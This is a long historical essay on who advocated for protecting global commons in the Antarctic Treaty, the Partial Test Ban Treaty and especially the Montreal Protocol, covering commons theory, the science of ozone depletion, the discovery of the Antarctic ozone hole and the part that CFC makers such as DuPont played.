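# Who spoke for the commons in the Montreal Protocol, the Antarctic Treaty and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and who would under AI

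## What is a global commons, and what does it take to speak for one?

A global commons is something that many states use or depend on and none controls, such as the open ocean, outer space, Antarctica or the atmosphere. Three times in the twentieth century, rival powers agreed to hold back from harming one. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 kept weapons off a continent, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the open air, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 began to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. No owner could complain or sue, so scientists, campaigners, officials and, at times, the firms doing the damage had to make the case for protection. To judge whether anyone could still make that case if AI systems did most of the work of firms, laboratories and governments, we need to know what those people did and why governments listened.

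Lawyers define a global commons by jurisdiction, and *Managing the Global Commons* (Schrijver, 2016) uses the term for areas and resources over which no state can exercise sovereignty. Schrijver traces the idea to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who argued in 1609 that nobody could own the sea, because nobody can occupy it and one ship's passage leaves as much sea for the next. Grotius said the same of the air. His argument holds only while people can use a thing without loss to others, and Schrijver points out that modern fishing fleets have long since made this untrue of the sea. Nuclear explosions and industrial chemicals made it untrue of the air as well.

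The legal definition of a global commons is unsettled. The glossary of IPBES, an intergovernmental body on biodiversity, lists the high seas, the atmosphere, Antarctica and outer space as global commons, and describes all four as the common heritage of humankind. Schrijver is more cautious. He reports that proposals to give Antarctica that status have failed, and seven states still claim parts of it. A state also has sovereignty over the air above its land, though he thinks the distinction between this air and the shared atmosphere is rather formalistic, because air moves. Use and control matter more than legal title to who protects a commons, because a chemical that escapes over Ohio can thin the ozone over Chile regardless of who has sovereignty over the air in between.

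### The three treaties

In the 1950s, seven governments claimed parts of Antarctica, and the United States and the Soviet Union both had scientists at work there. The continent could have become another site for military bases and territorial disputes. Twelve governments signed a treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. According to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*, these were the countries whose scientists had been active in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), as published by the United Nations, came into force on 23 June 1961. It bans military bases and manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste south of 60°S.

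The second agreement concerned fallout, the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles on land, food and people. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water (US National Archives, *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing state's borders. France and China did not sign (Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*).

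The ozone layer high in the atmosphere shields life from ultraviolet sunlight. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable industrial chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The rivals in this case were competitors in trade more than military enemies. The United States pressed for deep cuts, while the European Community, led by France, Italy and the United Kingdom, urged caution (Sunstein, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2008). Governments adopted the protocol on 16 September 1987. Its original terms required each party to freeze its use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998, with extra time for developing countries (UNEP, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1987). The first signatories were 24 countries and the European Economic Community (The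 Canadian Encyclopedia, *Montreal Protocol*). The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989 and now has 198 parties (InforMEA, *Montreal Protocol*).

### Why rivals damage what they share

The ecologist Hardin (1968) gave the standard account of the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. His best-known case is overuse, where people take too much out of a shared resource, but he also described pollution, where people put something harmful in. A polluter shares the harm from his waste with everyone else, and his own share is smaller than the cost of keeping the waste out, so he gains by polluting. Hardin's later Econlib encyclopedia entry, also titled *The Tragedy of the Commons*, applies this to the atmosphere, which people treat as a "common dump" because no one owns it.

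Suppose two rival countries, A and B, release the same pollutant. Each country that stops loses 10, in whatever units its government counts, and spares A and B harm worth 6 each.

| | B keeps polluting | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps polluting | A 0, B 0 | A +6, B −4 |
| A stops | A −4, B +6 | A +2, B +2 |

If A alone stops polluting, it pays 10, gets back 6 and ends at −4. If both stop, each pays 10, gets back 12 and ends at +2, which both would prefer to their starting point of 0. But A does better by polluting whether B pollutes (0 against −4) or stops (+6 against +2). The same is true for B, so neither stops and both stay at 0.

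Economists call this situation the prisoner's dilemma. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, used it in an early 1990s paper to explain why environmental treaties are hard to sustain. Two firms could sign a contract and have a court enforce it. An injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to appear or to accept a penalty. A treaty therefore has to be worth keeping in each party's own judgment. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett treats the lack of an outside enforcer as the essential feature of environmental agreements.

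Cooperation generally gets harder as more countries are added. The FAO paper works through a model of Barrett's in which ten identical countries each choose how much pollution to cut. If each acts only in its own interest, their combined net benefit is 38,000; if all cooperate fully, it is 200,000. The largest stable treaty has three members and brings the total to 57,200. A fourth country would gain 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out and still enjoying the cleaner air, so it stays out. The limit of three depends on the model's assumptions. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that for some problems three countries are too many, while for others even 200 is a small number. The limit depends on the details of the problem, some of which people can change.

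One of them is the cost of stopping, which a substitute can lower. A substitute is another way to get what the harmful activity provided, such as a replacement chemical or an underground nuclear test. Suppose a substitute cuts the cost from 10 to 5. A country that stops alone now gains 6 at a cost of 5 and ends at +1. Each country is then better off stopping whether or not its rival does, and when both stop, each ends at +7.

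Evidence can also make acting alone worthwhile, by raising the benefit a government perceives. If new research persuades a government that each country's restraint is worth 11 to it rather than 6, stopping alone at the old cost of 10 again yields +1. Research that no minister hears of has no such effect. In general, let *b* be what a country gains from its own restraint, *c* the cost of that restraint and *n* the number of countries that share the benefit. The group gains whenever *nb* exceeds *c*, but a country acts alone only if *b* exceeds *c*. The dilemma arises when *c* is between *b* and *nb*. Substitutes can end it by lowering *c*, and evidence can end it by raising *b* as the government perceives it.

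The ozone case offers a real parallel. Sunstein reproduces estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of the Montreal Protocol's costs and benefits for the United States, in 1985 dollars. The controls would cost $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion if the world took part, or $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone. On those figures, the United States was never in the dilemma, because it gained even by acting alone. Sunstein concedes that the science did not allow uncontroversial estimates and that the EPA may have had an interest in favourable ones. The estimated benefits also depend on counting skin cancer deaths avoided as far ahead as 2165, so they are sensitive to how one values future lives. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefit of acting alone fiftyfold, it would still have exceeded the cost.

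The other two treaties fit the example less well. Under the Partial Test Ban Treaty, a country that stopped its own open-air tests spared its people some fallout, but its generals also worried about falling behind, and a rival's gain in weapons was their loss. The Antarctic Treaty fits even less well. A government that kept its soldiers out of Antarctica gained little from its own restraint and a good deal from the restraint of others, so agreement depended less on cheaper alternatives and better evidence, and more on the terms of the bargain.

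### Four tasks

An advocate for a commons is a person or body that presses decision-makers to protect it, whatever the motive. Advocates' work falls roughly into four tasks: noticing the harm, making people care about it, carrying the demand into government, and making agreement easier. One person can do several, and the tasks need not come in that order.

Noticing is harder than it sounds, because the worst damage to a commons is often invisible. Nobody sees ozone thin or strontium settle on a pasture. Governments faced with such a problem often cannot tell what their own interests are, and they turn to people who claim to know. The political scientist Peter Haas studied these people and popularised a term for them. An epistemic community, in Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that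 policy needs. Its members share four things:

- principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about cause and effect, which link possible policies to outcomes;
- standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge in their field;
- a common policy aim, presumably out of a conviction that it will improve human welfare.

Atmospheric chemists who agree that CFCs destroy ozone and want governments to restrict them might well qualify, and Haas counts the ozone scientists among his cases. Chemists as a profession would not, since they share standards of proof but no policy. On Haas's account, a group that qualifies gains influence when uncertainty leads officials to ask for advice and the experts interpret the problem for them. Some experts then end up inside ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem becomes routine. Haas accepts that the distribution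 of power between states still affects how far governments follow the experts. One study in the volume he was introducing, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas away from political disputes.

Making people care is a separate job, and experts are not always good at it. A minister can ignore a finding in a journal without political consequences until people connect it with their own bodies or their children's. People made that connection with nuclear fallout. According to the National Archives, fears of genetic damage spread as it became clear that no region of the world had escaped radioactive debris. Public interest in the test ban negotiations, which began in 1955, stayed strong through eight years of uneven progress.

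Leverage is the ability to make a decision-maker worse off for ignoring you, by withholding votes, purchases, taxes, labour or expertise that it needs. In the two-country example, leverage changes the government's incentives but not the country's own costs and benefits. Suppose A's voters will punish the government if it keeps polluting, and the government counts that punishment as a loss of 5. Stopping alone still means a loss of 4, but that is now the smaller loss, so the government stops. An advocate without leverage can inform and plead, but the decision-maker can still do nothing. The Society Pages, a sociology site, lists leverage alongside information, symbols and accountability among the means in Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's work on activist networks. Leverage is probably the hardest of these to replace with eloquence.

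Only governments sign treaties, however, so someone has to take the demand to the officials who write negotiating positions and the ministers who approve them. Sometimes the people who do this already work in government. Sunstein cites Edward Parson's judgement that the biggest single reason for the size of the first CFC cuts was a faction of US officials who took up an extreme position and held it for months against growing opposition.

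Making agreement easier is the least visible of the four tasks. Engineers do it by developing a substitute, and lawyers can do it by drafting a clause. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty provides that nothing in the treaty amounts to giving up a territorial claim or recognising anyone else's, and that no activity under the treaty can strengthen or weaken one. Both claimants and governments that rejected every claim could therefore sign without conceding anything. The test ban's drafters made agreement easier by allowing underground tests, because negotiators could not settle how to verify a ban on them, as the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts. The signatories went on testing ever larger warheads underground, but global fallout fell sharply.

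### Speaking for the commons and speaking for oneself

Someone who speaks for a commons asks for its protection because of what it is worth to everyone who depends on it, including people who have no say. Most advocates in the three cases did this, but they also spoke for an interest in the commons, meaning they wanted it protected because of what it was worth to them.

The people who spoke for these commons also had narrower interests. The scientists who wanted Antarctica kept peaceful also wanted somewhere to work, and the treaty guarantees freedom of scientific investigation. Parents who feared fallout worried first about their own children. The EPA's estimates counted only benefits to Americans, though the policy they supported protected Australians just as well. Observers at the Montreal conference included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as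 well as the Chemical Manufacturers Association, DuPont Canada and an industry body called the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

An advocate for a commons can have selfish motives. Few have pure ones, and a chemical firm that backs a ban in order to sell the replacement still adds to the support for it. Scholars disagree about whose support mattered most. Motive does affect how far advocates will go, because those with a stake in a commons tend to stop pressing once that stake is safe. The preamble to the test ban declares the aim of ending all nuclear test explosions "for all time", but the public feared fallout most. Moving the tests underground removed most of the fallout, and testing continued. Interest also affects who gets to speak. A country that joins the Antarctic Treaty after the original signatories may take part in its decision-making meetings only while it shows its interest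 by doing substantial research in Antarctica, such as by setting up a station or sending an expedition. A poor country that would suffer from a melting or militarised Antarctica, but cannot afford a base, may sign the treaty but gets no vote on how the others run the continent.

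## How did scientists and the public build the case for protecting the ozone layer?

The case for protecting the ozone layer began in 1974, when two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy ozone. No instrument had yet detected any loss. Thirteen years later, as governments prepared to sign the Montreal Protocol, three decades of measurements still showed no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the chief US negotiator's testimony to a Senate committee (Benedick, 2005). For most of that time, advocates had little evidence beyond the chemistry, yet they were asking people to give up useful products to prevent a harm that hardly anyone could observe.

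### How CFCs destroy ozone

An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms (O₃), while ordinary oxygen has two (O₂). About 90% of ozone is in the stratosphere, roughly 16 to 50 km up, according to the review article *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013). Sunlight continually makes ozone there by splitting O₂ into single atoms, which join other O₂ molecules. Other reactions turn ozone back into ordinary oxygen, and the amount of ozone levels off when the two rates balance. A new way of destroying ozone therefore lowers the amount, even though sunlight keeps making more.

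CFCs can reach the stratosphere because they are so stable. In the lower air they react with almost nothing, and rain does not wash them out. Sunlight does not break them up there either, because the ozone and oxygen overhead absorb the short ultraviolet wavelengths that could. The molecules drift upwards for years until they meet that ultraviolet light, mostly between 25 and 35 km, and it knocks off a chlorine atom (Cl). Two reactions follow:

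Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving a molecule of ordinary oxygen. In the second, the resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) reacts with a loose oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone. The two oxygen atoms join to form another molecule of ordinary oxygen, freeing the chlorine atom to repeat the cycle. According to the 2013 review, a single chlorine atom can destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules. The cycle ends when the chlorine is locked into a compound such as hydrogen chloride and sinks into the lower air, where rain removes it.

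The chemists who worked this out, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, also saw that the damage would lag far behind its cause. They estimated that a CFC molecule would last 40 to 150 years, and that the air already held about five years' worth of world production. If factories kept releasing the same amount every year, the stock would grow until losses matched releases. For a molecule that lasts 50 years, the stock would level off at about 50 years' worth of production, ten times the level of the early 1970s. If governments waited to act until they could see damage to the ozone layer, any damage would keep getting worse for some time afterward, because CFCs already released would still be rising into the stratosphere.

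### Rocket exhaust and spray cans

Researchers found the danger while studying other things. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in every sample of air he took over the Atlantic. He assumed they were harmless and valued them mainly as a test of his new instrument, according to the notes to Peter Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). In 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan were studying exhaust from NASA's rockets when they worked out that chlorine could keep destroying ozone for decades, but as far as anyone knew, the stratosphere held very little free chlorine.

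Molina and Rowland found that CFCs were a large source of chlorine that could destroy ozone. In October 1973, Molina, then a postdoctoral researcher in Rowland's laboratory at Irvine, California, began studying what happened to CFCs in the air. The two had their answer by Christmas, according to MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007). They published it in *Nature* in June 1974, but it got little publicity until they presented it to the American Chemical Society that September.

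They then told people what to do about it, which many scientists avoid. With the help of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, they held a press conference and called for a boycott and a ban on CFCs in hairsprays, deodorants and similar products. They warned that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States. These details come from *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who worked on the treaty and are proud of it.

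The spray can was a good target because aerosols used about 70% of the CFCs produced, and Americans could give up hairspray far more easily than refrigerators. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* puts sales of CFC-powered cans at 2.3 billion in 1968. But the target also invited ridicule. Rowland later told MIT Technology Review that outsiders found it absurd that a deodorant could harm the whole planet.

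CFC makers fought back with full-page newspaper advertisements that questioned the science, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents. Andersen and colleagues also describe efforts to discourage federal funding for research likely to find fault with CFCs, and to blacklist academics who used their science to argue for policy. But the industry also paid for research. In 1972, two years before the warning, DuPont invited other manufacturers to study what CFCs did in the environment. Nineteen companies formed a panel that eventually spent at least $20 million on studies at universities and government laboratories.

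Boycotts and local bans gained ground in Oregon, Berkeley and Ann Arbor, and a split among the companies then turned these gains into a national shift away from CFC aerosols. SC Johnson dropped CFCs and advertised its products as safe for ozone, and competitors including Gillette followed. By the time federal agencies banned non-essential uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, almost every American company had already switched, according to Andersen and colleagues. Consumers had leverage because they could easily punish a firm by buying another brand. It is harder to say how much the boycott achieved by itself, because the replacements were also much cheaper, and firms might have switched anyway once someone showed that they worked. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands passed their own bans, but the rest of Europe kept using CFC aerosols.

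In 1977 Congress made a less visible but longer-lasting change when it authorised the EPA, under the Clean Air Act, to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", if the effect could reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. The agency no longer had to prove that a chemical had harmed anyone, or even that it had destroyed any ozone. Requiring proof of harm from a pollutant whose effects arrive decades late would have ruled out action until it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

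### The hole over Halley Bay

Interest then faded. The models grew more complicated and their forecasts milder, and by the early 1980s most scientists expected global ozone to fall by only about 1% a decade. They expected the first losses about 40 km up, where ozone is scarce, and nobody was looking for a collapse over Antarctica.

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since the 1950s with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which infers the amount of ozone overhead from how strongly the air absorbs different ultraviolet wavelengths. In about 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, who worked on the readings in Cambridge, noticed that the October averages had been dropping. His superior, Joseph Farman, suspected that the instrument was faulty. In Norton's *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999), Farman recalled that the team sent out a replacement, and that he and Brian Gardiner spent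 a Sunday in November 1984 rechecking the readings taken from direct sunlight, the most reliable kind. He was convinced above all by the fact that ozone levels, which used to be about the same after the polar night as before it, were now much lower afterward.

In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Halley Bay had fallen about 40% below its 1960s level. They blamed CFCs, although they could not show how the chemistry would work. The British chemical company ICI, which made CFCs, had seen the paper in advance and told Farman that the part about CFCs was not good science. Farman told Norton that he had agreed, but kept it in because CFCs were the only change he could see in the Antarctic atmosphere.

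Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two of the NASA scientists who handled the satellite data, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software flagged very low ozone readings as unreliable because its reference profiles did not go down that far. Their team noticed the flags within hours when it processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984. They deny a story that soon formed around the discovery, that the low readings were discarded and missed. Benedick told the Senate that satellites had missed the collapse because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. NASA Earth Observatory's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present* similarly says that the software set the low readings aside and scientists overlooked them.

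The team then lost time checking the satellite against a ground station. The South Pole station had reported about 300 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 3 mm thick at sea-level pressure, while the satellite showed about half that. The South Pole figure was wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. Readings for October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a conference abstract on the finding.

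Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, admits that he often told the legend himself before he checked it. He concludes that poor communication caused the delay more than blind faith in software did. Benedick was right that the software marked the low readings as suspect, but he seems wrong to imply that nobody noticed, since the NASA team submitted its abstract five months before Farman's paper appeared. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values, but he wrote to a centre that did not run the satellites, and NASA had not yet processed the data. Halley Bay's record would have settled the NASA team's doubts, but Farman's group had not been sending its readings to the world archive, partly because it expected to revise them.

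Benedick also said that in 1985 the British government, then opposed to strong controls on CFCs, stopped financing the mission that had found the hole "for obvious political motives", and that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association filled the gap. Andersen and colleagues confirm that industry money helped pay for research on the hole but do not mention a British cut. Later in the decade, a minister reported in Hansard's *ozone layer* that two public research councils each expected to spend about £700,000 on stratospheric ozone that year, and that the British Antarctic Survey's work was a major part of one council's programme. He added that the councils set those sums themselves, and in Hansard (1988) another minister also left basic research to them. A council could have cut the money in 1985 and restored it later, with or without prompting from ministers. But the claim of a political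 motive rests on Benedick's word, and he had spent those years negotiating against the British position.

### Turning a finding into a negotiating position

Governments had begun to negotiate before they heard of the ozone hole. In 1984, a group of states that had first met in Canada proposed controls. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) hosted these talks under its Egyptian director, Mostafa Tolba.

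The negotiators needed a body of science that all sides would accept. In 1984 NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began an assessment with UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization, a West German ministry and the European Commission. About 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* filled three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages. Benedick thought a shared account like this was essential to any agreement between governments that had started so far apart. European governments could hardly dismiss the work as American propaganda, because the European Commission had co-sponsored it.

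The case for protecting the ozone layer rested on the danger that CFC emissions would grow and the chemicals would build up in the atmosphere, not on proof that they were already doing harm. Benedick concedes that the models of the time predicted no global loss of ozone for at least twenty years if emissions held steady, and that the few available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease. In 1987 UNEP convened scientists to compare what the models predicted for ozone under different strategies for controlling CFCs, which gave the negotiators a rough idea of how much each strategy would help.

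Tolba made his clearest contribution to the scientific side a year later, in 1988, when he set up four expert panels to advise governments on when to tighten the treaty. The panels covered the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. Andersen and colleagues report that they accepted only qualified experts and published without political censorship. Tolba also let industry specialists onto the technology panel, particularly those from companies that had promised to give up CFCs.

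Environmental groups kept up the pressure outside the negotiations. In 1986, 79 European and American organisations called for an end to CFCs within ten years. Schoolchildren and campaigners opposed McDonald's foam packaging, and Greenpeace campaigned against CFCs at chemical plants in West Germany and Luxembourg. The following year, NRDC used EPA emissions data to shame the largest American users of CFCs, including General Motors, IBM and the US Air Force. Benedick credits the groups with generally avoiding talk of apocalypse. He required the same of his own delegation so that opponents would have no exaggeration to attack.

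Opposition within the Reagan administration nearly cost the protocol American support for strong controls. The main CFC industry lobby had accepted international controls in September 1986, and DuPont, the largest producer, had changed its stance too, but some officials still opposed environmental regulation. By Benedick's account, they tried late in the negotiations to reverse the US position and have him dismissed. They belittled the danger, claiming that people could solve the problem by wearing cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed them, and President Reagan eventually decided in favour of strong controls.

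Benedick had an obvious stake in this story, and he does not say who made the remark. The broad outline is easier to trust because it fits Edward Parson's picture of an embattled faction of US officials behind the first CFC cuts. Haas's notes to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* also list two Senate bills and a resolution on the issue in 1987. When Senator John Chafee asked Benedick at a hearing in May whether his bills had helped to secure a strong treaty, Benedick said they had. He may have been being polite, but his answer suggests that Congress had leverage the chemists lacked, since officials could dismiss a forecast about the stratosphere more easily than a Congress that was prepared to legislate.

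### Signing before the proof

Governments signed the protocol in September 1987 while scientists in Antarctica were still finding out what caused the hole. Since 1985, Farman's team had blamed chlorine, while others had attributed the hole to unusual winds lifting ozone-poor air from below or to the solar cycle. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that chlorine could destroy ozone through reactions on the clouds that form in the cold polar stratosphere. Molina and Rowland had left such reactions out of their 1974 calculations because almost nothing was known about them.

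The 1987 expedition used balloons, a DC-8 fitted out as a laboratory and a converted U-2 spy plane to measure the gases directly. The first results came out about two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed. They showed high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal loss of ozone so far. The expedition as a whole gave scientists what Schmidt calls definitive evidence for the chlorine explanation. Popular accounts often combine these events. MIT Technology Review, for instance, says the British discovery vindicated Rowland and Molina in 1985, but the cause of the hole was still in dispute then.

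The negotiators at Montreal probably had the ozone hole in mind, and it may have worried them even if they left it out of their calculations. Rowland had passed a NASA map of the hole to the *New York Times*, which printed it in November 1985, and similar images then spread around the world. In UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, Shanklin stresses that the hole was something clear-cut to show politicians. Benedick, however, says that during the talks most scientists regarded it as an anomaly because it did not fit the models. Bhartia and McPeters suggest that it arguably had no direct influence on the signing, though they have no doubt that it helped the public and policymakers to accept the phase-out afterwards.

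Proof of wider damage came in March 1988, when NASA and NOAA released the report of the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had reviewed all the earlier measurements from the air and the ground. The panel found that ozone had fallen by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986 over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, including North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. It linked the losses to CFCs and to halons, related chemicals that contain bromine, and said these chemicals were also responsible for the hole.

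The report also cast doubt on the calculations behind the treaty. The models used had predicted neither the hole nor the losses elsewhere, so they probably underestimated future losses. The hole had appeared only after chlorine over Antarctica passed about two parts per billion, roughly three times its natural level. By the late 1980s the concentration had reached three parts per billion and was still rising. Holding it steady would make the hole permanent, and the treaty's halving of CFC use would still let chlorine build up. In September 1988 the head of the EPA called for a total ban, and by March 1989 the twelve states of the European Community had agreed to one.

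### Experts, or the way they put it?

Haas claims that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers did much to shape this outcome. In his account, they gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write the resulting policies. They persuaded individuals and captured some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Most importantly, they won over the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation for every other government and company. He based the study on more than 35 interviews and on documents from UNEP and the US State Department.

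Much of the record fits Haas's account. The same findings were available in Washington, London and Paris, yet the governments drew opposite conclusions from them in 1987, so the evidence alone can't explain their positions. Haas can explain the difference by access. In Washington, believers in the theory held office, while in Europe, according to Benedick, company executives often sat on official delegations. But American companies had also already given up CFC sprays, and the EPA's estimates showed an enormous net benefit to the United States. Haas's claim also risks being circular. He counts concerned policymakers as members of the community, so it had influence almost by definition when those officials made policy. Evidence that scientists changed the minds of officials who had started out indifferent or hostile would support his claim better.

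The political scientist Karen Litfin puts more weight on how people framed the science, which she thinks mattered as much as the findings. She argues that those who selected and interpreted results for officials had a power of their own. The 1987 negotiations strongly support her view, because the findings could justify more than one policy. With emissions held steady, the models showed no global loss for two decades, which sounds like a reason to wait. If CFC use kept growing, they showed serious harm, and the size of the harm depended heavily on the assumed growth rate. According to Haas's own notes, damage to health was 90% greater in scenarios with 2.5% annual growth than in those with 1.2%. Somebody had to choose the growth rate and decide how many decades to count. Even the word "hole", which Rowland coined for what is really a severe thinning, was more alarming than a graph of October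 averages.

But framing had its limits. Campaigners described CFCs as a threat to health for more than a decade without persuading Britain or France. The European Community accepted a full ban only after the Trends Panel had reported measured ozone losses over Europe. Litfin's argument best fits the 1987 treaty, when governments had to decide how much risk to take on incomplete evidence. New findings did more than framing to bring about the stricter controls that followed, and by then Tolba's panels had given scientists a regular way to present those findings to negotiators.

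## Did cheap substitutes make the ozone treaty possible?

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, makers of spray cans could already replace CFCs with something cheaper, but makers of refrigerators, car air conditioners and circuit boards could not. Chemists knew of possible substitutes for those uses, but the companies developing them had mostly stopped about six years earlier because no customer would pay the price. Cheap substitutes therefore explain the American ban on CFC sprays in the 1970s much better than they explain the treaty. For most uses other than sprays, negotiators had only the industry's admission that it could probably develop substitutes within about five years.

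### DuPont drops its research and takes it up again

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of the CFC production capacity in the United States and nearly a quarter of the world's. After the 1974 warning, its managers asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. As a precaution, DuPont also spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, a study of how companies influenced the treaty.

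By the end of the decade DuPont's chemists had several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Limits on CFCs would have made the expensive ones worth selling, and in 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its controls beyond aerosols. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to resist the proposal. Then the Reagan administration, which had little interest in regulation, took office, forecasts of ozone loss fell, and DuPont stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" with cheaper CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports his explanation that the market, not company policy, had dictated the decision, although DuPont had lobbied against the rule that would have changed the market.

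Meanwhile, the CFC business was becoming less attractive. When DuPont and its domestic rivals lost the American spray-can trade, they lost an estimated 20% of the global market and were left with more factories than they needed. Adjusted for inflation, CFC prices barely changed for more than ten years. By 1987, CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the forecasts using the latest production figures. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the decline in sprays, and if that growth continued, almost every scenario they tested showed significant ozone loss. Steed also thought strict American controls were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont revived its research on substitutes that year, and in September it came out in favour of international limits,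 but it wanted governments to hold production at existing levels, not cut it. Its officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. The officials accepted the treaty's 50% cut as better than a faster phase-out imposed by Washington alone.

In March 1988, less than a week after the Ozone Trends Panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont went further and announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. It spent over $30 million on substitutes that year and over $45 million in 1989, more than any other company. A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think the managers hardly needed to discuss it, because they had concluded in 1986 that the company's future lay in substitutes. One vice-president also urged his colleagues to move quickly so that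 DuPont would get the credit instead of a competitor.

### What the European producers wanted

Limits on CFCs threatened European companies' spray-can business, which their American rivals had already lost. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the main British producer, had great influence over the British government, and CFC exports mattered to Britain's foreign earnings, as Sunstein reports. The industry warned that controls could eliminate tens of thousands of jobs, and most European governments settled for voluntary codes. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

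DuPont's change of position made the Europeans suspect that the Americans had secretly made a breakthrough and wanted a treaty that would force everyone to buy the result. By 1987 the Europeans had reluctantly accepted the case for a global limit, but they wanted it set high enough to allow some growth.

Their position weakened after the signing, partly because the companies had different amounts to lose. Hoechst, the largest German producer, got only about 0.5% of its revenue from CFCs and was moving out of low-profit bulk chemicals. In December 1988, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut, Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out, and in April 1989 it announced a target of 1995. The German government pressed the rest of the European Community to adopt the same date, while France, Britain and Spain held out for 2000.

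Falkner argues that environmental pressure alone cannot explain Hoechst's decision, because the company made it before Greenpeace activists climbed the cranes at its Frankfurt plant in the summer of 1989. The timing is weaker evidence than he suggests, since he also reports that campaigners had been targeting the company since late 1987. But Hoechst could afford to give in because CFCs were a small part of its business.

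Governments followed their companies even more clearly in a later dispute over replacement chemicals. The two main families were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. DuPont and Atochem invested in both, while ICI put more of its effort into HFCs. In the early 1990s most European governments wanted to phase out HCFCs early, while the United States and France defended them. Britain and the United States had swapped the roles they had played in the mid-1980s, and each wanted rules that suited its largest producer.

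### Was there money in a ban?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported regulation because it would let the company replace a poor business with a better one. CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, were cheap commodities, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them would require difficult chemical engineering and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large companies could compete. Customers would accept the higher price because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they would not switch while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

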